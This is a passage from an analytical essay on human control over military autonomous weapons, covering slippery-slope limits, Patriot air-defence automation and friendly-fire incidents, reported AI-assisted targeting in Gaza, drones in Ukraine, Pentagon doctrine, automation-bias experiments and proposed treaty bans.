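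Governments draw vague red lines even on nuclear weapons. Brewer and Miller report in *A Redline for Iran?* that President Biden promised Iran would never get a nuclear weapon while he was in office. His envoy then said that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's programme got "too close for comfort". A finished bomb would clearly cross Biden's line, but it is much less clear how many extra centrifuges would count as "too close for comfort".

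Altman's argument fits the addition of trucks to the drone's targets at month 24. Suppose both armies have so far avoided attacking each other's trucks with drones, because civilians use similar ones. An army that wants to start hitting trucks could begin with one towing a howitzer, since the enemy can hardly threaten retaliation over an attack on a gun. Later its drone could hit a truck that has just unhitched its gun, and then one that might be on its way to fetch it.

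Altman's theory may apply less well during a war than before one. The states he describes want to gain something without firing on the other side. A South Asian Voices review of a later article by Altman objects that this doesn't explain the conflicts between India and Pakistan, because neither avoids using force when it sees an opportunity. Two armies at war are already firing on each other. An army will look for grey areas only if it still fears some further escalation, such as drone attacks on its own supply trucks. Otherwise, it can add all the trucks at once.

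### Places to stop

Volokh admits that it is usually very hard to show that one decision caused a later one, and that a first step sometimes provokes a backlash that makes the next step less likely. He argues that slippery slopes would be rare if people had firm preferences and unlimited time to think about every decision.

Volokh also quotes a common objection from Wilbren van der Burg, that if we can stop now we will be able to stop later, so we needn't stop yet. He replies that "we" are not the same people in both cases. The officer who approves the first extension of the drone's search may be capable of stopping at month 12. But by then he may have moved to another post, and his successor may want to go further.

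To guard against this, an army could make each reviewer compare a proposed change with the original rules instead of the latest ones. For example, it could require a new decision by senior officials whenever the window had grown tenfold since they last approved it. Over the 27 months, they would have to review the drone three times after the original approval. This would probably help an army that wanted to control itself, but it would do little to reassure an enemy that couldn't observe the reviews.

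A slippery slope can also have a natural stopping place. In Vietnam, American forces greatly expanded their use of tear gas but seem to have stopped short of lethal gas. Volokh makes a related point about constitutional rights, that gun owners can accept registration with less fear of where it will lead if a court will strike down a total ban on guns. Similarly, states might argue more calmly about minutes and square kilometres if there were a firm limit that no extension could cross.

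The most obvious place to draw the line is when a weapon first attacks something that no person has chosen. Amoroso and Tamburrini draw it roughly there by default. The drone seems to reach this line by month 12, when it is allowed to attack any tank.

The change is less sharp than it looks. At month 6, the drone is allowed to attack any tank in a chosen formation, but its software probably can't tell those tanks from others passing by. It may therefore already be attacking tanks that nobody chose, although its orders don't allow it.

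### What an enemy or an inspector could see

A drone attack looks the same to a tank's crew whether or not a person chose the tank as the target. Examining the drone's wreckage won't settle the question, because the drone would need a camera and stored images even to find one particular tank that a person had chosen. If the drone had no radio, nobody could have chosen the target after launch, but someone may have chosen it beforehand from a reconnaissance photograph.

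Occasionally the circumstances of an attack will show that no operator chose the target. Suppose the defenders know that their jamming cut off a drone at noon, that a tank drove into the area at one o'clock, and that the drone hit it at two. No operator could have chosen that tank unless the drone had regained its link before the attack. Evidence this good must be rare. But if one attack in twenty provided it, independently of the others, the defenders would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one such case in fifty attacks. A regular practice is therefore much easier to detect than a single breach. Fifty attacks is a lot to wait for, though, and the other side could still blame a software fault.

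An inspector with full access could compare the operator's log with the drone's own record to see whether a person had marked the target before the attack. Inspecting the drone alone might not be enough, because the same hardware can run with or without that requirement, and an army could load a stricter mission file on the morning of the inspection. He would need records from actual attacks and some reason to believe that nobody had edited them. Those records would also show which vehicles the drone fails to recognise, and few armies would share that information with anyone who might pass it to the enemy.

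## What recent wars show about limits of degree

The drone whose rules loosened over 27 months is imaginary, and armies don't publish such histories of their real weapons. Outsiders learn about human control in recent wars mainly from accident inquiries, leaks, wreckage and auditors. Inquiries look at failures, leaks often come from people who objected to what they saw, and a wreck reveals little about its crew's orders.

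To show slippage, the sceptic also needs at least two observations of the same practice at different times. Slippage means that the same army, under the same standard, lets people do less than they used to. Comparing a new weapon with an old one is not enough, because the new one may leave people with less control even though nobody has loosened a limit. An American air-defence missile has one of the fullest records of such observations.

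### How Patriot became automatic

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes how crews came to rely on automatic mode.

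When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft and airliners also fly, and Hawley's early studies suggested that its software handled ambiguous cases badly.

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to hit short-range ballistic missiles as well. When Iraq fired Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, the crews switched to automatic because a person can't work through all the steps of shooting down a ballistic missile in the time available. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home very confident in the system, and probably too confident. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that official figures credited Patriot with success against 79 per cent of the Scuds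 fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, while a congressional report put the overall figure below 9 per cent.

Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that the Army was heading for trouble, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. Instead, the Army cut the crews' training and assigned less experienced soldiers to them.

All this happened under a US law that since 1987 has barred such systems from using lethal force "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" (Bode and Watts). Nobody has defined what that decision involves. Hawley, who calls the requirement "positive human control", writes that it had little effect on how the Army developed or used its air defences. Officials were confident that they met it even if they had done little more than put somebody at the console.

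This roughly fits the sceptical argument, since the standard stayed in force while the crew's role shrank from authorising each shot to watching for mistakes. But only half of the standard is a matter of degree. "Appropriate" is vague, whereas a person seems either to make an affirmative decision or not, and in automatic mode the system fires if the crew does nothing. The Army could presumably answer that switching the system on was the decision. If so, it kept a fairly clear rule but changed what counted as following it, which weakens the case for expecting clear wording to prevent slippage.

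### Two friendly aircraft

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. According to FlightGlobal, a Royal Air Force investigation found that the equipment that identified the Tornado as friendly had failed. It also found that the Patriot crew was working on its own because parts of the battery's communications system were still on their way to the Gulf.

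The British inquiry put the crew's decision time at about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. Either way, the crew had little independent information to check the system's display against.

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted each shot reviewed before firing. They kept the launchers on standby, so Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody brought a launcher to "ready". About a week later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it. Three airmen died in the two incidents.

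The standby rule was as clear as a rule about control can be, since a launcher is either on standby or ready. It also required a deliberate human act before every shot. It failed because the officer who performed that act did not know, or had forgotten, what it would do.

Patriot fired in eleven engagements in that campaign, and two of them hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and only nine enemy missiles threatened the areas Patriot defended.

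Those figures help explain why watching for mistakes is hard. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. Because real targets are rare, a system can treat friendly aircraft correctly almost every time and still shoot down friendly ones in two of its eleven engagements. Nearly all the crews never shot at a friendly aircraft during the campaign, and that experience would have taught them that trusting the system was safe.

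The board also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The crews engaged all nine missiles, and none did any damage. So automation brought benefits, and it was not the only problem. The board also blamed the identification equipment and the poor links between air-defence systems, and it warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Nobody can say with confidence that a crew in semi-automatic mode would have spared the Tornado.

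The evidence that human control slipped gradually is stronger than the evidence about what caused the accidents. In his 2007 review for the Army, Hawley concluded that developers and users had "edged into" the situation by degrees, as each upgrade added automation and shifted the crew further toward supervising. He had been warning about this since 1992, so he was not neutral, but the Army's investigators reached similar conclusions about training. When the Army tested new software meant to correct the problems, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft still happened far too often.

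### What air defence made normal

At least 89 armed forces use air-defence systems that can identify, track and shoot down targets. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 of these systems and studied human control in four cases where such a system shot down the wrong aircraft. They argue that the effects reach well beyond Patriot. They conclude that, over decades of use, upgrades moved operators from controlling the weapon to monitoring it, and that this created an unspoken norm among armed forces that a few seconds to veto a shot is enough human control.

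On their account, nobody had to propose or defend this standard. States bought the systems and kept using them, and diplomats later cited air defence as an unproblematic kind of autonomy. Definitions that experts fit partly to existing practice, as Horowitz and Scharre did, will also be loose if practice has already loosened.

The four cases support the general argument unevenly. Only the Patriot case clearly shows operators trusting the machine too much. When the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's instruments displayed the aircraft's altitude correctly, but the crew disregarded them. It is uncertain how much control humans had over the Buk launcher that destroyed flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. The Iranian crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in 2020, killing all 176 people on board, was probably operating its system manually. The crew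 had tried to get permission to fire but could not get through, and it had about ten seconds to decide.

All four cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often operators catch an error in time. Bode and Watts also support a new treaty, and they published with Drone Wars UK, a campaign group. They infer the norm from what states do and from the lack of objections. The inference is plausible, but they do not show that an officer in one country accepted less control because another country had done so.

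### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known reports of machine-assisted targeting concern Gaza, where the Israeli military used software that recommended targets to people, who then ordered the strikes. The software was not an autonomous weapon, but the reports describe how little control a person's approval may provide.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that marks people as suspected militants. According to extracts in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), it marked tens of thousands of people. Early in the Gaza war, according to Abraham, the Israeli army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and reported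 spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

Approval is nominal when a person still signs off on a strike but no longer really checks it. Such approval would still comply with a rule that "a human approves every strike."

The account comes from six unnamed intelligence officers. The Washington Times (2024) notes that the Guardian also received their accounts, but this is not independent confirmation because the sources were the same six people. One officer gave the 20 seconds when describing his or her own habit, so it can't serve as an average.

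The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, it said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the rival accounts. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, gave a version much closer to the military's. They said that the software contributes only a very preliminary step, and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then study its recommendations in a "target room".

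Both accounts could be partly true, because the military described what analysts *must* do, while the officers described what they did. Snook found the same gap between procedure and practice in the shootdown of the two Black Hawks. The Conversation also cites an Israeli intelligence source who said in 2023 that it was "not feasible at all" for a person to review every machine-generated target. If that was right, a rule requiring a review of each one would very likely have led people to sign off quickly.

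However, the Lavender reports don't show that human control weakened over time. They give no figure for how long officers spent on each target before the war, and they attribute the loose checking to an early, general approval from superiors.

### One order at one o'clock

Senior Israeli commanders also changed the limits on expected civilian deaths in Gaza. A New York Times investigation published in December 2024 drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, according to GDN Online. Its main finding, as summarised in Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, was that immediately after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the military let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of targets even when up to 20 civilians were at risk. Officers could now attack ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours instead of waiting until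 a fighter was alone outside.

A senior command issued the order at exactly 1 p.m. that day, Ynet reports. A single decision moved the limit a long way within hours, rather than by gradual slippage. The new limit, twenty, was more precise than "proportionate", but that precision did not keep the stricter practice in place. The military had set the figure by itself and could change it without telling anyone.

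Ynet reports that the military denied the allegations. In its reply to the newspaper, quoted by JTA, the military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement but said its methods had consistently followed the law. The two sides seem to disagree mostly about whether the new rules were lawful and how officers applied them.

JTA repeats one case from the investigation that allows a rough comparison of strikes before and after the reported change in the rules. In 2014 a senior commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad escaped an Israeli attempt to kill him because of warnings meant to protect civilians. In 2023 the military struck without warning and killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* counts 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The count fits the reported change,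 but it can't show which strikes the old rules would have forbidden.

An army can raise the number of civilians it is willing to endanger without using software to choose any targets. But combining a higher limit with quick approval would make both worse, since quick approval produces more strikes and the higher limit lets more of them go ahead.

Gaza is also a poor test of limits that enemies keep because they fear each other. Hamas had just killed about 1,200 people in Israel, most of them civilians, and the military pointed out to the Times that Hamas made no effort to follow the laws of war. Israel had little reason to expect Hamas to match its restraint. In October 2023, a limit the Israeli military had set for itself failed when it was hardest to bear.

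### Drones in Ukraine

One would most expect operators to lose control in Ukraine, because both armies jam each other's radio links. Claims are also hardest to check there, because manufacturers want to sell drones and Ukraine's intelligence service has reason to make Russian ones look alarming. Reuters (2026) reports that armed forces have used AI-assisted "semi-autonomous" weapons in conflicts including Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf. In the Pentagon's usage, "semi-autonomous" would mean that a person still selects the target.

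The practice with the best evidence is terminal guidance, in which software finishes an attack on a target that an operator has chosen, as in the Ukrainian strike that Salon describes. If the drone loses contact a kilometre from the target and flies at 100 km/h, the software controls it for 36 seconds. Nobody can call off the attack in that time, but the same is true of an artillery shell in flight, and a person chose the target. Terminal guidance is therefore a fairly modest loss of control, at least if the software does not switch to another vehicle on the way.

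Evidence of longer windows is weaker. It comes mostly from Ukraine's analysis of wrecked Russian V2U drones, and that analysis does not show whether a person chose a target before any particular flight.

The V2U drones recovered in late 2025 had no radios. If earlier ones carried working radios, Russia went from a drone that a person could supervise to one that nobody could. That may be the closest thing to documented slippage in human control in Ukraine. But jamming may already have made the radios useless, in which case removing them made no difference in practice.

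The V2U's reported target list is narrow for such a large search area, and published accounts do not establish that it has since widened. Signs of widening would include a series of wrecks with increasingly long lists of stored images, or repeated attacks on civilian vans by drones without radios.

On the Ukrainian side, the technology allows the further step that UNN's expert outlined, leaving a drone to search an area by itself, but this is not a documented practice. The same distinction applies to loitering munitions in general, which usually operate with human approval but appear able to attack without it, according to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. A maker's demonstration can prove that a weapon has this ability, but not how often crews have used it in combat.

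The evidence from Ukraine points more clearly to new capability than to a loosening of existing limits. Earlier small drones could not find a target without a pilot, so armies did not need a rule on how long a drone could search for targets. Officers who already have drones that can search on their own, and who are short of pilots, will probably write the first such rules.

### Plans in Washington

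The United States has debated how much control to keep more openly than Russia has, but it has made some of its plans quietly. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how its forces choose targets, without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document and reported on it in June. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

A new chapter on the future describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would then go from starting an attack to watching for a reason to stop it, as Patriot crews did. The chapter adds that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries may require completely autonomous systems.

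The drafters also warn against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and hold commanders responsible whatever tools they use. They want "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for decisions made with AI, but supply none. The request is notable because their organisation's existing standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not define which levels are appropriate.

A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply may be consistent with the doctrine, since it describes the present and the disputed chapter is about the future. But it lets the Pentagon decide which decisions are critical. The claim that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets is true only if "AI" excludes older software, because Patriot in automatic mode does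 both.

Doctrine is evidence of what planners expect rather than what crews do. The Joint Staff said the revision followed several years of work and drew on exercises and war games. The revision also contains new guidance on reducing harm to civilians, so not all of it points towards looser limits.

In a report of 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon was developing ten AI projects. Some were weapons and others were tools for surveillance or planning. The GAO surveyed one official from each project about six principles from a 2021 Pentagon memo, which include real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* says that four of the ten officials reported that their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles. Three did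 not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use.

Six officials had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Looking for risks is part of following the principles, so this is not a bad sign in itself. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole Pentagon.

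The GAO's findings on staff matter more. The office that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had three, and the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the other posts. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to clarify responsibilities and address the shortage, but had not carried them out by 22 October. Three people cannot check 300 projects closely, just as an operator cannot study thirty video feeds, so the principles can lose force without any change to their wording.

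Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans a headquarters to bring the armed forces' drone efforts together and build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. The headquarters would reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. This is a policy plan and not yet evidence of battlefield practice, but it will make operators scarcer relative to drones unless the Pentagon trains them just as quickly.

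### Slips, jumps and a reversal

The record shows both weakening human control and new capability, but Patriot is the only well-documented case of control weakening gradually. Much of that happened between wars, as the Army grew used to the system and trained its crews less. During wars, control tended to fall in larger steps. Patriot crews switched to automatic mode when the Scuds came, and the Israeli military changed its limits in an afternoon.

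This counts somewhat against the sceptic's account of *how* limits fail. Armies under pressure may not need to loosen a limit gradually, particularly if they have no fear of losing the enemy's restraint and the enemy can't see the limit. The evidence fits premise 4 better, since each loosening gave commanders something they badly wanted. It may also be biased towards sudden changes, because an order has a time and a signature, while a hundred small adjustments on a laptop may leave nothing for a journalist to find.

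Armies sometimes tighten control in the middle of a war. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, withdrew the crews' authority to fire even in self-defence and required its specific permission for every shot. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile usually arrives before anyone can get permission. The crews fired no more missiles in that campaign, and similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

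The new rule was simpler than "positive human control" and easier to enforce, because a Patriot launch is obvious for miles around, while a commander might argue about whether a crew had exercised enough judgment. The Air Force also had an unusually strong reason to impose it, since the dead were British and American. Commanders feel much less pressure when strikes happen farther from friendly forces and a mistake kills only the enemy's civilians.

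The rule also turned out to be easy to keep, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop. The commanders never had to choose between following it and stopping a Scud headed for one of their bases.

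## Requiring a person to approve every target

After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force required specific permission for every shot. The simplest candidate for a bright line on human control is a general version of that rule, under which no weapon may attack a target until a person has decided to attack that particular target. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default is nearly the same.

The rule looks clear-cut because it forbids software to choose any target for itself. David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, similarly distinguishes in Task & Purpose between AI that supports choosing and striking targets and AI that controls the process.

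Both sides would probably recognise the line, because soldiers and diplomats already talk about keeping a "human in the loop". But that phrase is less clear than the rule. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) points out that people can define the loop however they like. The US Air Force, for example, wants fighter pilots to "call plays" for uncrewed aircraft flying with them. It is unclear whether a pilot who does this is in the loop, but it is easier to say whether the pilot chose the target.

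The enemy would rarely see a breach of this rule, but it is slightly easier for a side to prove that it complied. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, and a cable left across a field shows that someone could have watched the attack to the end. It doesn't show that they chose the target, and the cable limits how far the drone can fly.

Whether armies could accept the rule depends on the weapon. It would hinder them little where operators have a good link to the weapon. Under heavy jamming, an army would have to give up many attacks on moving targets far behind the front, and a ship would be defenceless against some missiles.

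### What counts as approving a target

Suppose an officer studies an aerial photograph, marks forty parked vehicles and approves them all with one click. This follows the rule if the officer looked at each vehicle and could have removed any of them. But if the vehicles drive away and the drones can't tell them from others of the same type, the officer has in effect approved a type of vehicle.

Approving a list in advance works well for targets that don't move or change, such as bridges, but a house where an enemy commander slept on Monday may contain only his relatives by Friday. Lists can also preserve old mistakes. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, discusses an American strike that killed nearly 200 civilians at a school in Minab, Iran. Faulty historical data appears to have caused it, and RUSI blames a lack of human diligence. A treaty could make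 approvals expire, but states would have to agree on how many hours or days they last.

An officer who approves an area and lets a drone attack any armoured vehicle inside it has chosen a target class and an engagement window, but not a specific target. The rule can exclude this by requiring that somebody be able to point to the object before the weapon attacks it.

A weapon that fires unless its operator vetoes the target within some seconds would still fire if the operator fainted. Nobody has to decide on the target, so the rule forbids such a weapon. Operators may also be too slow to use a veto. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes a hypothetical drone that clears a room ahead of soldiers and kills someone after a split-second judgment that he is a combatant. Its commander won't always be able to step in. Requiring a positive order would prevent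 such attacks, but an operator with ten seconds to approve a target has no more time to think than one with ten seconds to veto it.

Missile defence needs an exception, because some missiles arrive before anyone can approve a shot. The narrowest version would let software choose only munitions in flight as targets, since they have nobody on board. That line is still fairly clear, but the weapon depends on how its software classifies an object, and Patriot's software classified a British Tornado jet as a missile. Navies also use the Phalanx gun against aircraft, so they would probably ask for a wider exception.

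States could therefore write a workable rule in a paragraph. It would require a person to pick out the particular object before each attack and order the attack on it, unless the object is a munition in flight. This rule is more complicated than "no gas", but it clearly permits or forbids most of the doubtful practices.

### Approval without checking

The rule requires a person to approve every target, but it doesn't require them to check each one carefully. It would have stopped the army that loosened its drone's controls over 27 months from letting the drone hunt any tank it could find. But the army could still have given each operator only six seconds per target and had a human decision on record for every attack.

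An army that wants less control can get around a rule requiring a person to approve every target. It can keep the wording and the signatures but let the checks lapse, so that approval becomes nominal. Under a graded standard, it could instead stretch the meaning of "appropriate".

Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) gives three reasons why people approve targets without careful review. Faster decisions leave less time to deliberate, long lists of targets make careful review harder, and people tend to defer to AI output that looks authoritative. The usual example is the report of 20-second reviews in Gaza, but in *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They attribute how Israel used Lavender, an AI targeting system, to the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

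Armies may not have decided what a real check would involve. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, published Australian doctrine does not yet specify what standard applies to a commander who approves an AI's recommendation in under 90 seconds.

Even nominal approval restricts an army somewhat. It rules out drones that choose and attack targets on their own, limits attacks to the number people can click through, and identifies a person who approved each strike. But people approving targets this way won't catch many of the software's mistakes.

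### Experiments on over-trust

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than it deserves. The largest military experiment on it, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft and judged from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

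Respondents changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Moderate familiarity seems to make people more deferential. But these figures include sensible changes of mind, and the survey took place in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

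In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. They focused on the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the survey respondents in 9.0 per cent.

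Those percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of about 8 and 18 per cent. The cadets also got 77 per cent of their practice answers right, against 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than chance. The model adjusts for this difference in skill, and the researchers suspect that training explains the remaining gap between the groups, but they cannot prove it.

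People did much worse in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online watched eight pictures flash past, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its mark and had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they decided whether to fire a missile.

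Although the robot had told everyone it could make mistakes, the laboratory group reversed 58 per cent of their answers when the robot disagreed, and the online group reversed 67 per cent. Accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online.

Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks, since the cadets could check the aircraft against a guide, while the people in the missile experiment had only their memory. In the laboratory, those who deferred to the robot had been 49 per cent confident on average, compared with 66 per cent for those who did not. So people may defer mainly when they have nothing of their own to check the advice against. An officer who sees only a recommendation and a blurred image similarly has little to check the recommendation against.

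Some research finds that people trust AI too little rather than too much. A Carnegie Endowment report (2026) describes an experiment its author ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. People approved strikes more readily on information from human intelligence officers than from software, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. More detailed information removed the gap, and the researchers found no automation bias, though the report's author warns against relying on a single study. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, nobody with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, but people who defer without realising it wouldn't mention it.

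### From the laboratory to combat

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on explaining AI to its users, suggests that experiments exaggerate automation bias. Nine studies found the bias and four did not, but many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work.

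Other differences may make officers more likely than the cadets to miss errors. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the AI was wrong about half the time. An officer may review targets for months with software that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people miss more errors when automation is consistently accurate, and Patriot crews learned to trust their system in this way. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that automation bias is worst under the conditions that make autonomy useful, such as fast decisions and lost communications.

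The experiments therefore give some evidence that trained people catch most errors if they have time and can check for themselves, but little evidence about how a tired reviewer with 600 alerts an hour would do. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are mistakes. Reviewers who miss 8 per cent of the mistakes would approve four wrong strikes, and those who miss 18 per cent would approve nine. If reviewers approved every target without checking, all 50 would go ahead.

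### When software frames the choice

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that a careful reviewer with plenty of time may still decide very little. She is worried about AI agents that use large language models to plan how to reach a goal. An army might use one to combine reports from many sensors. If a commander asks which of several trucks is carrying a hostage, the agent decides which cameras to consult, which of two conflicting reports to believe, and whether to ask a person for help. By the time an officer sees the answer, the agent has made most of the judgments behind it.

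Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor. The police report that a suspect was near the scene of a murder and owned the right type of gun, but leave out a video that gives him an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but an innocent man is in court because the police left out the video. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a similar "triage trap", in which the software filters out other possible targets before the commander sees them. In ordinary automation bias, the commander sees several possible targets but gives too much weight to the one the software ranks highest.

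Human staff have always filtered what commanders see, but an intelligence officer can explain why he left something out and be held accountable for it. Davidovic thinks language models are too opaque for this, and that people could supervise such an agent in real time only with the help of another AI.

It is unclear how far armies have gone in using AI agents this way. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's software for managing battles, runs on such an agent, although the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. If her argument is right, an army could have a person approve every target and still leave most of the judgment to software. She considers a ban on these uses unrealistic and proposes, among other things, limits on how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome, which is also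 a matter of degree.

### Remedies for hollow review

A minimum review time would at least prevent six-second approvals. If six reviewers each work eight hours a day and must spend ten minutes on each target, they can review 288 targets a day. If the software proposes 2,000, the army must find 36 more reviewers, drop 1,712 targets, or cut the minimum to about 86 seconds. A cap of 48 targets per reviewer would have the same effect as the ten-minute minimum, and would make it harder to add targets by lengthening the shift.

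Auditors could check either limit against the army's logs, though an enemy could not. But the number is arbitrary, and a cut from ten minutes to eight will look harmless. A bored reviewer can also just let the ten minutes pass. *Tools of war and virtue* raises another problem of scale. The moral obligations attached to an action can change as it grows, and a single operator may not see enough of the whole to notice. A reviewer may find each of forty strikes reasonable without ever considering their combined effect on a town.

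An army could avoid picking a number by requiring reviewers to record their own judgment before the software shows its recommendation, since it could simply check whether they had done so. Holbrook and colleagues suggest something similar, citing an experiment in which measures that made people think harder reduced over-trust, though the task was planning healthy meals. But answering first would not help if the software had already filtered the reviewer's evidence.

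Requiring written reasons creates a clear yes-or-no test only of whether the reviewer wrote something. The log doesn't show whether the reasons were any good, and a reviewer with 48 targets to get through will soon be reusing a stock phrase. The log would still help investigators after a bad strike, and a reviewer who expects an investigation may take more care.

A second reviewer is easy to require and to count. If two reviewers each miss 18 per cent of the software's mistakes, and the reviewers err independently, about 3 per cent of the mistakes will get past both, but the figure could stay close to 18 per cent if they look at the same screen or the second trusts the first. To keep them independent, the army would have to give the second reviewer the underlying intelligence and hide the first one's answer. That would take roughly twice the staff time, and an army with too few reviewers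 would be tempted to let the second one approve the first one's decision without checking it.

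## Bans on particular kinds of autonomous weapon

A rule about how people approve targets can fail if the reviewers are careless. Several proposals avoid this problem by restricting the weapons themselves. They would bar software from selecting certain targets, or bar armies from owning certain weapons, regardless of how many people gave their approval.

Bans on particular kinds of autonomous weapon resemble "no gas" more closely than a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" does. They still have to meet the same four conditions: the limit is all-or-nothing, the enemy can see a breach, both sides recognise the same line, and an army would be willing to keep to it in a war it might lose.

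### Weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". UN Secretary-General António Guterres supports the idea, and in October 2023 he and the ICRC's president jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a moral line that nobody should cross, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). ICRC (2026) asked the UN expert group to add the ban to its draft. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups want a protocol with the same structure, which would ban some autonomous weapons and control the rest.

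The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* calls the type of target perhaps the most important factor, because worries about human dignity and moral responsibility are strongest when a machine targets people.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people depends on what triggers the strike. An autonomous weapon compares what it senses with a stored profile, which either describes a person or doesn't, so nobody has to decide how much autonomy is too much. But soldiers spend much of a war in or near objects that autonomous weapons could still attack under the ban.

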